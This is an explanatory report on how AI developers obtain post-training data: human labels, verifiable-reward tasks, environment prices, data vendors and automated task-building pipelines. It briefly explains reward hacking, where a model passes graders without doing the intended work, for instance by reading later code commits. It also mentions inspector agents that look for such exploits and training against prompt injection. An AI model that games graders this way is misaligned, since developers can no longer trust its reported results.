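# Human data, human feedback and training environments as limits on AI development

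## The human work in training a language model after pre-training

A large language model is a program that continues text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions or carry out instructions, because it may follow a question with another question, as a web page might. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it is meant to make the model useful and able to complete tasks. People supply much of the material for post-training by writing example answers, judging which answers are better, setting up simulated jobs and writing the programs that score the model's work on them.

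AI systems now do part of this work, but people disagree about how large that part is and whether the remaining human work slows AI development. The disagreement matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven software progress speeds itself up while computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Human labour would limit the pace of that progress if each round of improvement needed new material that only skilled people could make, but not if AI systems could make the material or a small amount were enough.

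### Demonstrations and preference labels

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full public account of the older part of post-training. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the results with their own judgements, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement.

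The contractors began with demonstrations, which are worked examples that a model learns to imitate. They are called expert demonstrations when the work requires a skilled person. Given a prompt, the contractor wrote the answer a good assistant would give, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce it. The training set held 12,725 prompts, of which contractors wrote 11,295 and customers supplied 1,430. Contractors wrote most of them because customers at the time rarely sent GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions. These figures overstate the writing involved, since the researchers built several training examples from one instruction by swapping the sample cases inside it. The answers to contractor-written prompts averaged 38 tokens, perhaps thirty words.

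Next came preference labels, judgements of which of two or more model answers is better. For each of 33,207 training prompts a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one sitting produced between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the whole set ran to hundreds of thousands. On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number in place of a person's verdict. Training pushes the numbers towards this relation:

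probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means that labellers would choose A about 73% of the time.

The last step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT wrote answers to 31,144 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No one labelled anything during this step. The researchers added a penalty for drifting far from the version trained on demonstrations, because training a model too hard against a reward model's score produces answers that score well without being good. Developers can repeat the cycle by having contractors compare answers from the improved model and training a new reward model on those comparisons.

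The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions, revised them during the project and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Even with screening and instructions, contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and to save money the researchers gave most comparisons to a single contractor. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. Because these figures are so close to the rate at which contractors agreed with one another, more labels of the same kind would probably have added little.

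In 2022, forty people and some tens of thousands of prompts were enough to change what a language model was good for. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

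### Tasks that a program can score

A reward model approximates an opinion, but some tasks leave less room for opinion, such as doing a sum or writing a program that runs. For these tasks, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check the answer instead of a reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. People no longer need to compare answers, but someone has to find or write the question, establish the correct answer, and decide what counts as a match.

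The current wave of this training began with OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, according to Barber and Denain. Their article for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI draws on interviews and messages from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers. Since o1, developers have moved to longer jobs, which need more than a question and an answer. An environment is the simulated setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet application. A task is an instruction inside that environment together with a grader, which is a test, program or judging model that scores each attempt. One copy of an office application may hold hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often holds just one.

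In an invented coding task that follows the usual format, a task builder takes a repository containing a calendar library and picks a commit (a saved state of the code) at which adding one month to 31 January causes a crash. The builder packages that state with an operating system and the tools needed to run it. The instruction reads: "Adding a month to 31 January raises an error. It should return the last day of February. Do not change results for other dates." The model can read files, edit them and run commands until it stops or reaches its step limit. The grader then runs 43 tests that the model could not access. Three of them, covering 31 January in an ordinary year, 31 January in a leap year, and 31 August, failed on the original code and should now pass. The other 40 passed before and must still pass. (The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified labels the same two groups FAIL_TO_PASS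 and PASS_TO_PASS.) The attempt scores 1 if all 43 tests pass. Otherwise it scores 0, even if the model fixed the original error.

Most of the skill in building a task lies in choices that cannot be seen in the finished package. The instruction must contain everything a correct solution needs. The tests must reject wrong repairs but accept correct ones that the builder did not think of. The builder must also remove later commits from the repository, or the model may look up the repair. That would be a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task's author intended. If no attempt succeeds, a second person may have to solve the task unaided to show that it can be solved. Tests are also a limited measure of software quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass while some reflect better engineering decisions, which the tests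 cannot detect. Where work has no single right answer, people write a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader uses to score it, and this brings back much of the judgement that RLVR had removed.

A task's grader can score any number of attempts without further human effort, whereas a preference label covers only one comparison between particular answers. How many of those attempts the model learns from depends on how hard the task is for it at that point in training.

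### Why a task has to suit the model

A common training method makes this dependence exact. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO normally needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good a result to expect. GRPO does without it. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

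advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When only the final result has a score, every token in the attempt receives the same advantage, including those in any false starts on the way to a success.

Suppose the model tries the calendar task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The two successes push up as hard in total as the six failures push down. (The exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out; the version that divides by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

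If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The developer has then paid for eight attempts whose scores give the model nothing to learn from.

Larger groups help with hard tasks because they are more likely to include a success. If a task's pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that the grader accepts, is 2%, a group of eight attempts has only about a 15% chance of including at least one success. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 as the average number of attempts needed to get both a success and a failure, where p is the pass rate. The table applies both calculations, assuming that attempts are independent.

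| Pass rate | Chance that 8 attempts include both outcomes | Chance that 64 attempts include both outcomes | Average attempts until both occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 50 |
| 25% | 90% | over 99.9% | 4.3 |
| 70% | 94% | over 99.9% | 3.8 |
| 98% | 15% | 73% | 50 |

These figures fit what practitioners say they want. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed asked for a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested a mixture, with some tasks at 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, because tasks out of reach at the start become learnable after some training. A developer might discard a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%, probably because the model has less left to gain from it than from a harder task. The formula does not require this, since at 70% nearly every group still contains both successes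 and failures.

A set of tasks becomes less useful for training as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025) describes an openly published training system and reports that, within a single run, the model solved a growing number of prompts on every attempt, leaving fewer that it could still learn from. The system therefore draws extra prompts and discards those with a pass rate of 0 or 1 until the batch is full. This keeps the training signal steady but does not create new tasks, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it discards the hard problems from which a model might learn most. Its own method makes more attempts at those problems instead. More computing power can thus partly make up for a lack of well-matched tasks, but it does not help when the model has no chance of solving a task. Even at a pass rate of one in a thousand, one success takes a thousand attempts on average, which may be worthwhile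 for a short mathematics problem but probably is not for a software task lasting hours.

Grading errors also matter more on hard tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias, giving larger advantages where nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. A single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about +7.9. If the grader accepted that attempt by mistake, training strongly reinforces a failed attempt.

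### When a shortage of data becomes a bottleneck

"More data" can mean greater quantity, quality or coverage. Greater quantity means more examples of the same kind, such as another thousand bug repairs in the same programming language. Higher quality means better examples of the same skills, such as bug repairs with tests that accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one. Broader coverage means examples of skills not yet in the data, such as handling an insurance claim when the existing data covers only coding.

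Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time against the FLAN model and 79% against the T0 model. Even the version trained on demonstrations alone, with 12,725 prompts, did slightly better than both. The public collections leaned towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training data, which favoured it, but the result shows that, for these requests, about 13,000 prompts of the kinds customers sent were more useful for training than a million examples that matched them poorly. InstructGPT sometimes accepted a false premise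 in an instruction, and the researchers suspected that too few training prompts contained one. It also hedged too much, which they attributed partly to their own instruction that labellers reward humility, so collecting more labels under that instruction would not have reduced the hedging.

An input is a bottleneck if more of it would noticeably speed progress and neither money nor AI labour can quickly supply it. Preference labels for InstructGPT met the first condition but not the second, since OpenAI could hire forty contractors to produce them. Heavy spending on data is ambiguous evidence of a bottleneck, because it shows that developers expect the data to be worth having but may also show that they can buy it.

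The idea that environments might be such an input is older than the present market. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a July 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Richard Ngo asked how easily training could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the broad range of intellectual work people do. His "easy paths hypothesis" was that many environments would push a capable learning system towards general intelligence, while his "hard paths hypothesis", which he thought deserved serious attention, was that such environments are rare. Chess, Go and StarCraft had each seemed to test intelligence, but each had produced programs good at only one game. Ngo worried more about the coverage and design of environments than about their number.

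A commenter replied that environments were not the constraint at the time. The commenter argued that no one had failed at Go because they lacked a simulator, that existing Atari games remained unsolved, and that GPT-3 had not gone through its training text even once. Ngo granted that the claim was much weaker for the present than for the coming decades, and proposed asking instead whether researchers with 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms ten years more advanced would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI. If not, environments would become a bottleneck unless someone worked on them first.

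Barber and Denain now call the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities". Their interviews also bear on the second condition. One founder said that experts are not that hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work is difficult as the numbers grow. If so, money can buy expert labour faster than it can buy supervision. But many of the people interviewed build or sell environments, and so have reason to think them scarce and important. *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, a September 2025 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly dismisses the argument that better environments will lift progress above its existing trend, and predicts a fairly steady pace instead. The two positions are compatible, because developers may need a growing supply of new tasks just to stay on the trend. A shortage would then slow them down, even though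 a surplus would not speed them up by much.

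## What AI companies buy from data vendors, and at what price

A shortage of tasks should affect what developers pay for them. Most contracts are confidential, so outsiders know about the trade mainly from interviews, leaked financial documents and analysts' estimates. Barber and Denain's interviews give the most detailed account of prices.

### Prices of tasks and environments

Several interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, though a few especially complex software engineering tasks cost as much as $20,000. Environments cost more. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, put a copy of a website at around $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging app Slack. A developer can spread that cost over many tasks, so a $300,000 environment used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Contracts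 often come to six or seven figures a quarter.

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A vendor who sells exclusively gives up sales to others, and the customer pays partly to keep its training methods from competitors. The premium is therefore a poor guide to how hard the material is to make.

The price range also covers products of very different quality. One researcher complained that many builders have an AI model produce a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training. Another worried about contractors who secretly use language models for work that the customer believes a person did. Like the founder who called quality control during growth the main bottleneck, another founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard limited the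 company's revenue. Good tasks could therefore be scarce even if the average price is low.

Developers also build tasks themselves. This avoids paying a vendor's margin, keeps their training priorities confidential and suits fields such as AI research, where their own staff are the experts. One founder had recently seen substantially more of this in-house work. Vendors' sales therefore understate what developers spend on tasks and environments.

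### What the vendors earn

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting tool and now hires lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists as contractors to make training material for AI developers. According to financial documents obtained by The Information, its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run.

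Gross revenue includes what Mercor pays its contractors. A Chinese summary of the same report, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. It also gives Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, as about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expected a margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. In July 2026 the company was in early talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026).

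Mercor has also bought companies that make environments. In February 2026 it acquired Sepal AI, which makes training data, benchmarks and environments, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), an announcement from Orrick, the law firm that advised on the deal. In July it bought Deeptune, as Fortune (2026) first reported. Deeptune builds copies of office software such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack in which models practise, and Mercor was already a customer. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had invested in Deeptune a few months earlier and told Fortune that he did so mainly with a later purchase in mind. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) quotes Foody as writing that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves". Foody had a commercial reason to say this, having just bought a company that sells environments. But Mercor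 already had a network of more than five million specialists, so its purchase of Deeptune, which had rebuilt hundreds of business applications in two years, suggests that access to people was not enough to build environments as fast as Mercor wanted.

Scale AI, one of the older labelling companies, has moved in the same direction. Its head of product for environments said in February 2026 that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Scale's other labelling work may have shrunk, or it may have grown more slowly.

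Only outside estimates of revenue exist for most of Mercor's competitors. *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026), by the market research firm Sacra, puts Scale's annualised revenue at $1.5 billion and Surge AI's revenue at $1.2 billion. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for Surge in 2025. Handshake, which started as a job site for college graduates, reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million, according to *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg). According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia, Micro1's revenue grew from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, and the company kept $150 million to $200 million of the $500 million.

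Counting Mercor at its June 2026 pace of $2 billion a year, these five companies together take in about $6 billion a year before paying contractors. This total is rough because the estimates come from different dates and some of the revenue comes from evaluating models instead of training them. It is consistent with Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which reports that AI companies' spending on external data has risen to billions of dollars a year. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, September 2025) put annotation spending at roughly $1 billion a year for each leading developer.

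AI systems already do part of the vendors' work. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites a statement by Foody that Mercor spends more on language model tokens than on its employees. That comparison counts only permanent staff and leaves out the contractors, who receive most of the company's revenue.

### What a billion dollars of tasks would cost to use

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain cite this plan. At the prices they give, $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each or 5 million at $200.

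The developer must then pay for the computing power to train on the tasks. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates this at about $2,400 per task. That is $1.2 billion for 500,000 tasks and $12 billion for 5 million. The table adds two other prices and holds compute per task constant, although long tasks probably need more.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute to train on them | Tasks' share of the combined cost |
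|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion | 8% |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $2.4 billion | 29% |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion | 45% |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $0.12 billion | 89% |

At most of these prices, the developer spends more on running the task than on buying it, so a bad task is expensive even when its price is low. A $200 task that doesn't improve the model also wastes $2,400 of compute. Buying and running one $1,200 task that works would cost $3,600, less than the $5,200 for two $200 tasks of which one fails.

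These figures also suggest that vendors could supply ordinary tasks fairly easily. Doubling the price of a $200 task would raise the combined cost of buying and using it by only 8%, so developers short of such tasks could afford to bid the price up substantially. Yet ordinary tasks still sold for a few hundred dollars. This reasoning does not extend to $20,000 tasks, where human work makes up most of the combined cost.

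Even a billion-dollar purchase involves a modest amount of labour. Micro1 pays people $50 to $90 an hour to annotate videos of robots, according to Ámbito's *Ali Ansari y Micro1*. If two-thirds of $1 billion went to contractors at $90 an hour, it would buy about 7.4 million hours, or a year of full-time work from about 3,700 people. Lawyers and doctors probably charge more, so the same money would buy fewer of their hours. Most professions have far more than 3,700 qualified people, but a few specialities may have only a handful.

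Mercor has published one example of the effect of an ordinary-sized purchase. Its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for further training of an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At Barber and Denain's prices, the 1,928 tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Mercor reported the result itself, and it does not show how much the model would have gained from the same number of cheaper tasks.

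Developers could afford much larger purchases. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the figure for 2025. They expect Anthropic, though smaller, also to spend far more on compute than on environments.

### Sales to Chinese laboratories

Vendors can sell the same material to several customers, including some in China. Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the figure comes from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of data labelling, and EconoTimes points out that Forbes gave no separate amount for training environments.

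In November 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, named nine vendors that it linked to Chinese laboratories, on evidence that varied by company. It had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. It also cited reports that AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, gets half of its $100 million annual revenue from Chinese customers. Forbes had put the Chinese share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at 2%. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of a later Forbes article, reports that Foody then confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1%. Even at 2% of $2 billion, Mercor's Chinese revenue would be only $40 million a year. With AfterQuery's reported $50 million, the total is $90 million, so if the $500 million estimate is right, most of the money goes to other vendors.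 Surge AI may be one of them, because SemiAnalysis believes that it sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai.

Selling the same product to another customer costs a vendor practically nothing, according to ChinaTalk, and Inc. Russia gives a gross margin of 80–90% for the data that Micro1 can sell to several customers. Chinese laboratories reportedly seek out products that American developers have already bought, because earlier customers have found the faulty graders and bad data. Since the expert work behind an environment can serve many models, the industry's need for such work depends more on how many different tasks developers want than on how many models they train.

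However, exclusive contracts prevent reuse, and tasks lose their value as models learn to solve them. ChinaTalk argues that vendors therefore have reason to sell to as many customers as they can before that happens. Eventually, a developer may do better to have a strong model such as GPT-6 Astra make the examples, or even the environment, than to buy them.

Dagher wants the United States to stop these sales, arguing that American vendors have know-how that China lacks. He cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. He also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories and found almost no comparable data industry in China. China has enough doctors, lawyers and programmers, so if its laboratories buy from American vendors, the ability to organise experts and check their work may be harder to find there.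 An equally good explanation is that the vendors sell them, at a low price, material that American developers have already paid for.

### Whether expert time is the constraint

Several people in the industry say that experts themselves are in short supply. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), an essay published in July 2025 by Mechanize's founders, argues that simple labelling by low-paid workers was enough for early chatbots, but that experts' "tacit knowledge, skills, and experience are now the bottleneck". Its example is a model meant to take over an infrastructure engineer's job. The training would have to cover security, failures, growing demand and long-term maintenance, and a specialist might need months of continuous attention to build suitable tasks. On this view, even a large pool of part-time contractors would not solve the problem. The essay ends by inviting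 software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize.

Trajectory Labs builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The tasks require people who are very good at such attacks, and Peter McIntyre, the company's chief executive, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He also warned that building too quickly produces "slop".

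Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months and now sells datasets for bioinformatics and laboratory work, expects AI developers to have to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data collection in the coming years, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. That is about 16 times the five vendors' present annual gross revenue. Ho argues that existing data covers little of the world's work, and that much of this work depends on context and is hard to turn into a task with a grader. Even a record of an expert doing the job well, he says, does not show whether another approach would have worked.

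All of these speakers earn more if developers believe that expert data is scarce. They also see the work first-hand, and their commercial interest can also favour saying that experts are available, because vendors want customers to believe they can deliver. The founder who told Barber and Denain that experts are not hard to find is also a vendor, selling environments. The two accounts may describe different parts of the market, since a vendor can recruit a thousand competent accountants more easily than a hundred of the best prompt-injection attackers.

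Ho's forecast also leaves open whether data would limit the pace of AI development. If $100 billion buys the missing data within a few years, the data is expensive but obtainable. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who studies how fast AI might improve itself, expects something like this. "The market economy will find a way," he told Transformer. It is largely untested whether the market can do so within the months that the fastest forecasts allow.

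### Telling scarcity from easy supply

Most public figures give only total spending, which is price multiplied by quantity, so they don't show whether a developer bought more or paid higher prices. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on tasks at $1,000 each one year and $300 million the next, tripling the vendor's revenue. If the price stays at $1,000, the developer's purchases rise from 100,000 tasks to 300,000. If the price rises to $3,000, the developer still gets only 100,000 tasks.

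Prices over time for tasks of fixed difficulty would distinguish between the two. A buyer could measure difficulty by the pass rate of one unchanging older model and the hours a specialist needs to solve the task. If difficulty isn't held fixed, the average price will tend to rise as models improve, because developers replace easy tasks with harder ones. Barber and Denain's price range comes from a single period and mixes many kinds of task, so it cannot show a trend.

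If specialists were the scarcest input, they should be able to demand a growing share of what developers pay. But at Mercor, the share going to contractors and other direct costs fell from about 73% to 67% as gross margin rose from 27% to 33%. This is weak evidence against a general shortage of experts, since the margin may also have risen because Mercor sold more material that it could reuse. Hourly pay in narrow specialities would be a better measure. If pay rose steeply for prompt-injection experts but stayed flat for accountants, that would support both McIntyre and the founder who finds experts easy to hire.

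A forecast of rapid AI progress depends on whether AI companies can buy more tasks and how soon vendors can deliver them. If a vendor delivers 10,000 acceptable tasks as quickly as it once delivered 1,000, supply is keeping up. If the larger order takes much longer, or the customer rejects a growing share of the work, supervision and quality control are limiting output, even if the price stays the same. The revenue growth of Mercor and Micro1 suggests that vendors can expand within months, but it does not measure how many of the new tasks were good enough to train on.

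Idle compute would be the most direct sign of a bottleneck. A developer short of suitable tasks would leave processors reserved for reinforcement learning unused, or keep running tasks that its model already solves nearly every time. OpenAI's research compute is projected to double, which suggests that the company does not expect a lack of tasks to leave much of it idle. But research compute is also used for experiments and generating data, so it could keep growing even if a lack of better tasks held back reinforcement learning.

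## What developers publish about who makes their training data

Sales figures cover what developers buy, but not how many tasks they make themselves or how much of that work models do. The best evidence on both is the technical reports that some developers publish with new models. The most detailed reports of 2026 come from Chinese developers that also release their models' weights, so outsiders know more about how DeepSeek and Xiaomi make their tasks than about how OpenAI does.

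### Early recipes with models as writers

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training data produced partly by contract workers and partly by models. Annotators supplied prompts, compared pairs of answers, marked how much better the preferred one was, and sometimes edited it to improve it. Meta did this in six rounds. For most demonstrations, the model wrote the answer. It typically produced 10 to 30 candidates for each prompt, and a reward model trained on the annotators' labels picked the best.

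Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for coding. Early experiments had shown that training the largest Llama 3 model on its own output did not help and could make it worse. One remedy was to run each generated program against tests, return any errors to the model, and keep only the exchanges that ended in a passing solution. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model then corrected them. The tests added information that the model's output lacked, and most later recipes depend on a similar check.

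In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison, Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used almost no new human preference labels. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated answers from a range of models, and its ratings served as the labels. The demonstration set held about 939,000 prompts, some from public datasets and some written by models. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used roughly 30,000 prompts, made up of school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. The project needed no large labelling workforce partly because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o with human feedback and people had already written the mathematics problems for earlier datasets.

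### DeepSeek's generated environments

DeepSeek went further in January 2025. Its report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 describes a trial version, R1-Zero, that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning with no demonstrations, using programs to check the answers. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek gathered several thousand readable examples, partly by having people clean up R1-Zero's output, and trained R1 on those first. These examples mainly fixed the style. After a round of reinforcement learning, the model generated about 600,000 reasoning examples for the next stage of imitation, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other subjects. The training also needed questions with reference answers, and a large stock of these already existed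 for mathematics and programming.

No such stock existed for work with software tools. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, lists about 85,000 tasks in which the model acts over many steps:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 50,275 | Real search tools | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real code repositories | Existing bug reports and fixes |
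| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real code interpreter | Existing problems |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Generated | Written by models |

Models therefore wrote about 64% of the instructions, but only 5% of the tasks ran in an environment that a model had built. Those 5% are the closest thing in the report to training material made without people. An AI agent, which is a model that can run commands and use tools, built them in five steps:

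1. DeepSeek gives the agent a category, such as planning a trip, and an isolated computer with a command line and web search. The agent collects or invents the relevant data, such as hotels, prices and opening hours, and stores it in a database.
2. The agent writes tools for querying the database, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It proposes a simple task together with two programs, one that solves the task and one that checks a solution. The solving program may use only the tools and ordinary logic. It may not read the database directly, which ensures that a model with the same tools could find the answer. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent revises either program until they agree.
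4. The agent makes the task harder and updates both programs. If the tools no longer suffice, it adds more.
5. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempts each finished task, and DeepSeek keeps only those with at least one success in 100 attempts. This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks.

DeepSeek chose tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Suppose a traveller must choose one of 20 hotels, one of 30 restaurants and one of 40 sights for each of three days. There are 24,000 combinations for one day and about 14 trillion for the whole trip. Finding a trip that meets a budget and a dozen other conditions may take a long search, but checking a proposed plan takes only a few lookups and sums. Because checking is easier than solving, a model can write tasks that it usually fails to solve. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 12% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 62%.

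The agreement between the two programs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same agent wrote both. If the agent misreads a budget for the whole trip as a daily budget in both programs, they will agree and the task will still be wrong. Requiring one success in 100 attempts would not reliably catch the mistake either, since some attempts may misread the budget in the same way. The method also suits tasks with explicit conditions better than tasks such as writing a persuasive legal brief, for which no short checking program exists.

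### Task production in 2026

By September 2026 DeepSeek was training its models to build tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company scored each task for difficulty and correctness and used both scores as rewards to train the model to build better tasks. It calls the model's ability to do this "far from perfect". It also rechecks tasks whenever a new training run produces new attempts at them.

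Several agents share the work of building a coding task. The first checks whether a project will run in isolation, chooses a starting point in its history and decides what the grader should test. Another installs the software, writes the tests and the instruction, and removes traces of the answer. Several more attempt the task. An inspector agent then reads the environment and the attempts, looking for factual errors, tests that do not match the instruction, and ways to reward hack. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent corrects it and sends it back.

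People contribute mainly at the start of this process. DeepSeek's employees and outside partners use its latest model in their ordinary work and can choose to share records of their sessions. DeepSeek picks out complex sessions and those in which the model did badly, and turns them into coding tasks. For office work, it builds imitations of the software that appears in the records, so that it can reproduce a failure and train the model to avoid it. A person who reports a failed invoice reconciliation contributes a realistic task without writing a grader or a model answer. This kind of input takes people little extra work, and it grows as more of them use the model. It covers only the kinds of work those people try to do, so a company whose testers are mostly programmers will learn little about insurance claims.

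Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, draws on more sources. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes tasks derived from code changes on GitHub, employees' own programming requests, detailed specifications, and functions that agents find in existing code. Xiaomi also uses material from public collections and licensed data vendors, and agents extend some tasks into longer ones. Where a code change has no adequate description, a language model writes one from the finished repair and is instructed not to give away the solution. Agents write the tests for employees' requests.

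Agents build the office environments too. One plans a workplace, others create its files and databases, and a reviewer compares names, dates and figures across them. Another agent writes the tasks. Each task's rubric is a list of yes-or-no items. A program checks facts such as a value in a database, and a language model judges more open-ended content. A review agent then studies attempts by stronger and weaker models and revises criteria that are too strict or too lenient. This process produced thousands of environments. During reinforcement learning, an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6 does the grading.

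For cybersecurity, MiMo-V2.6 had to produce an input that triggers a particular known bug. The bugs came from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software and offers tens of thousands of bugs that people have confirmed by hand. Grading takes almost no effort because a program can compare the type and location of the crash with the original report. But so many examples exist only because people had already confirmed the bugs, and *MiMo-V2.6* says that no other security task has nearly as many.

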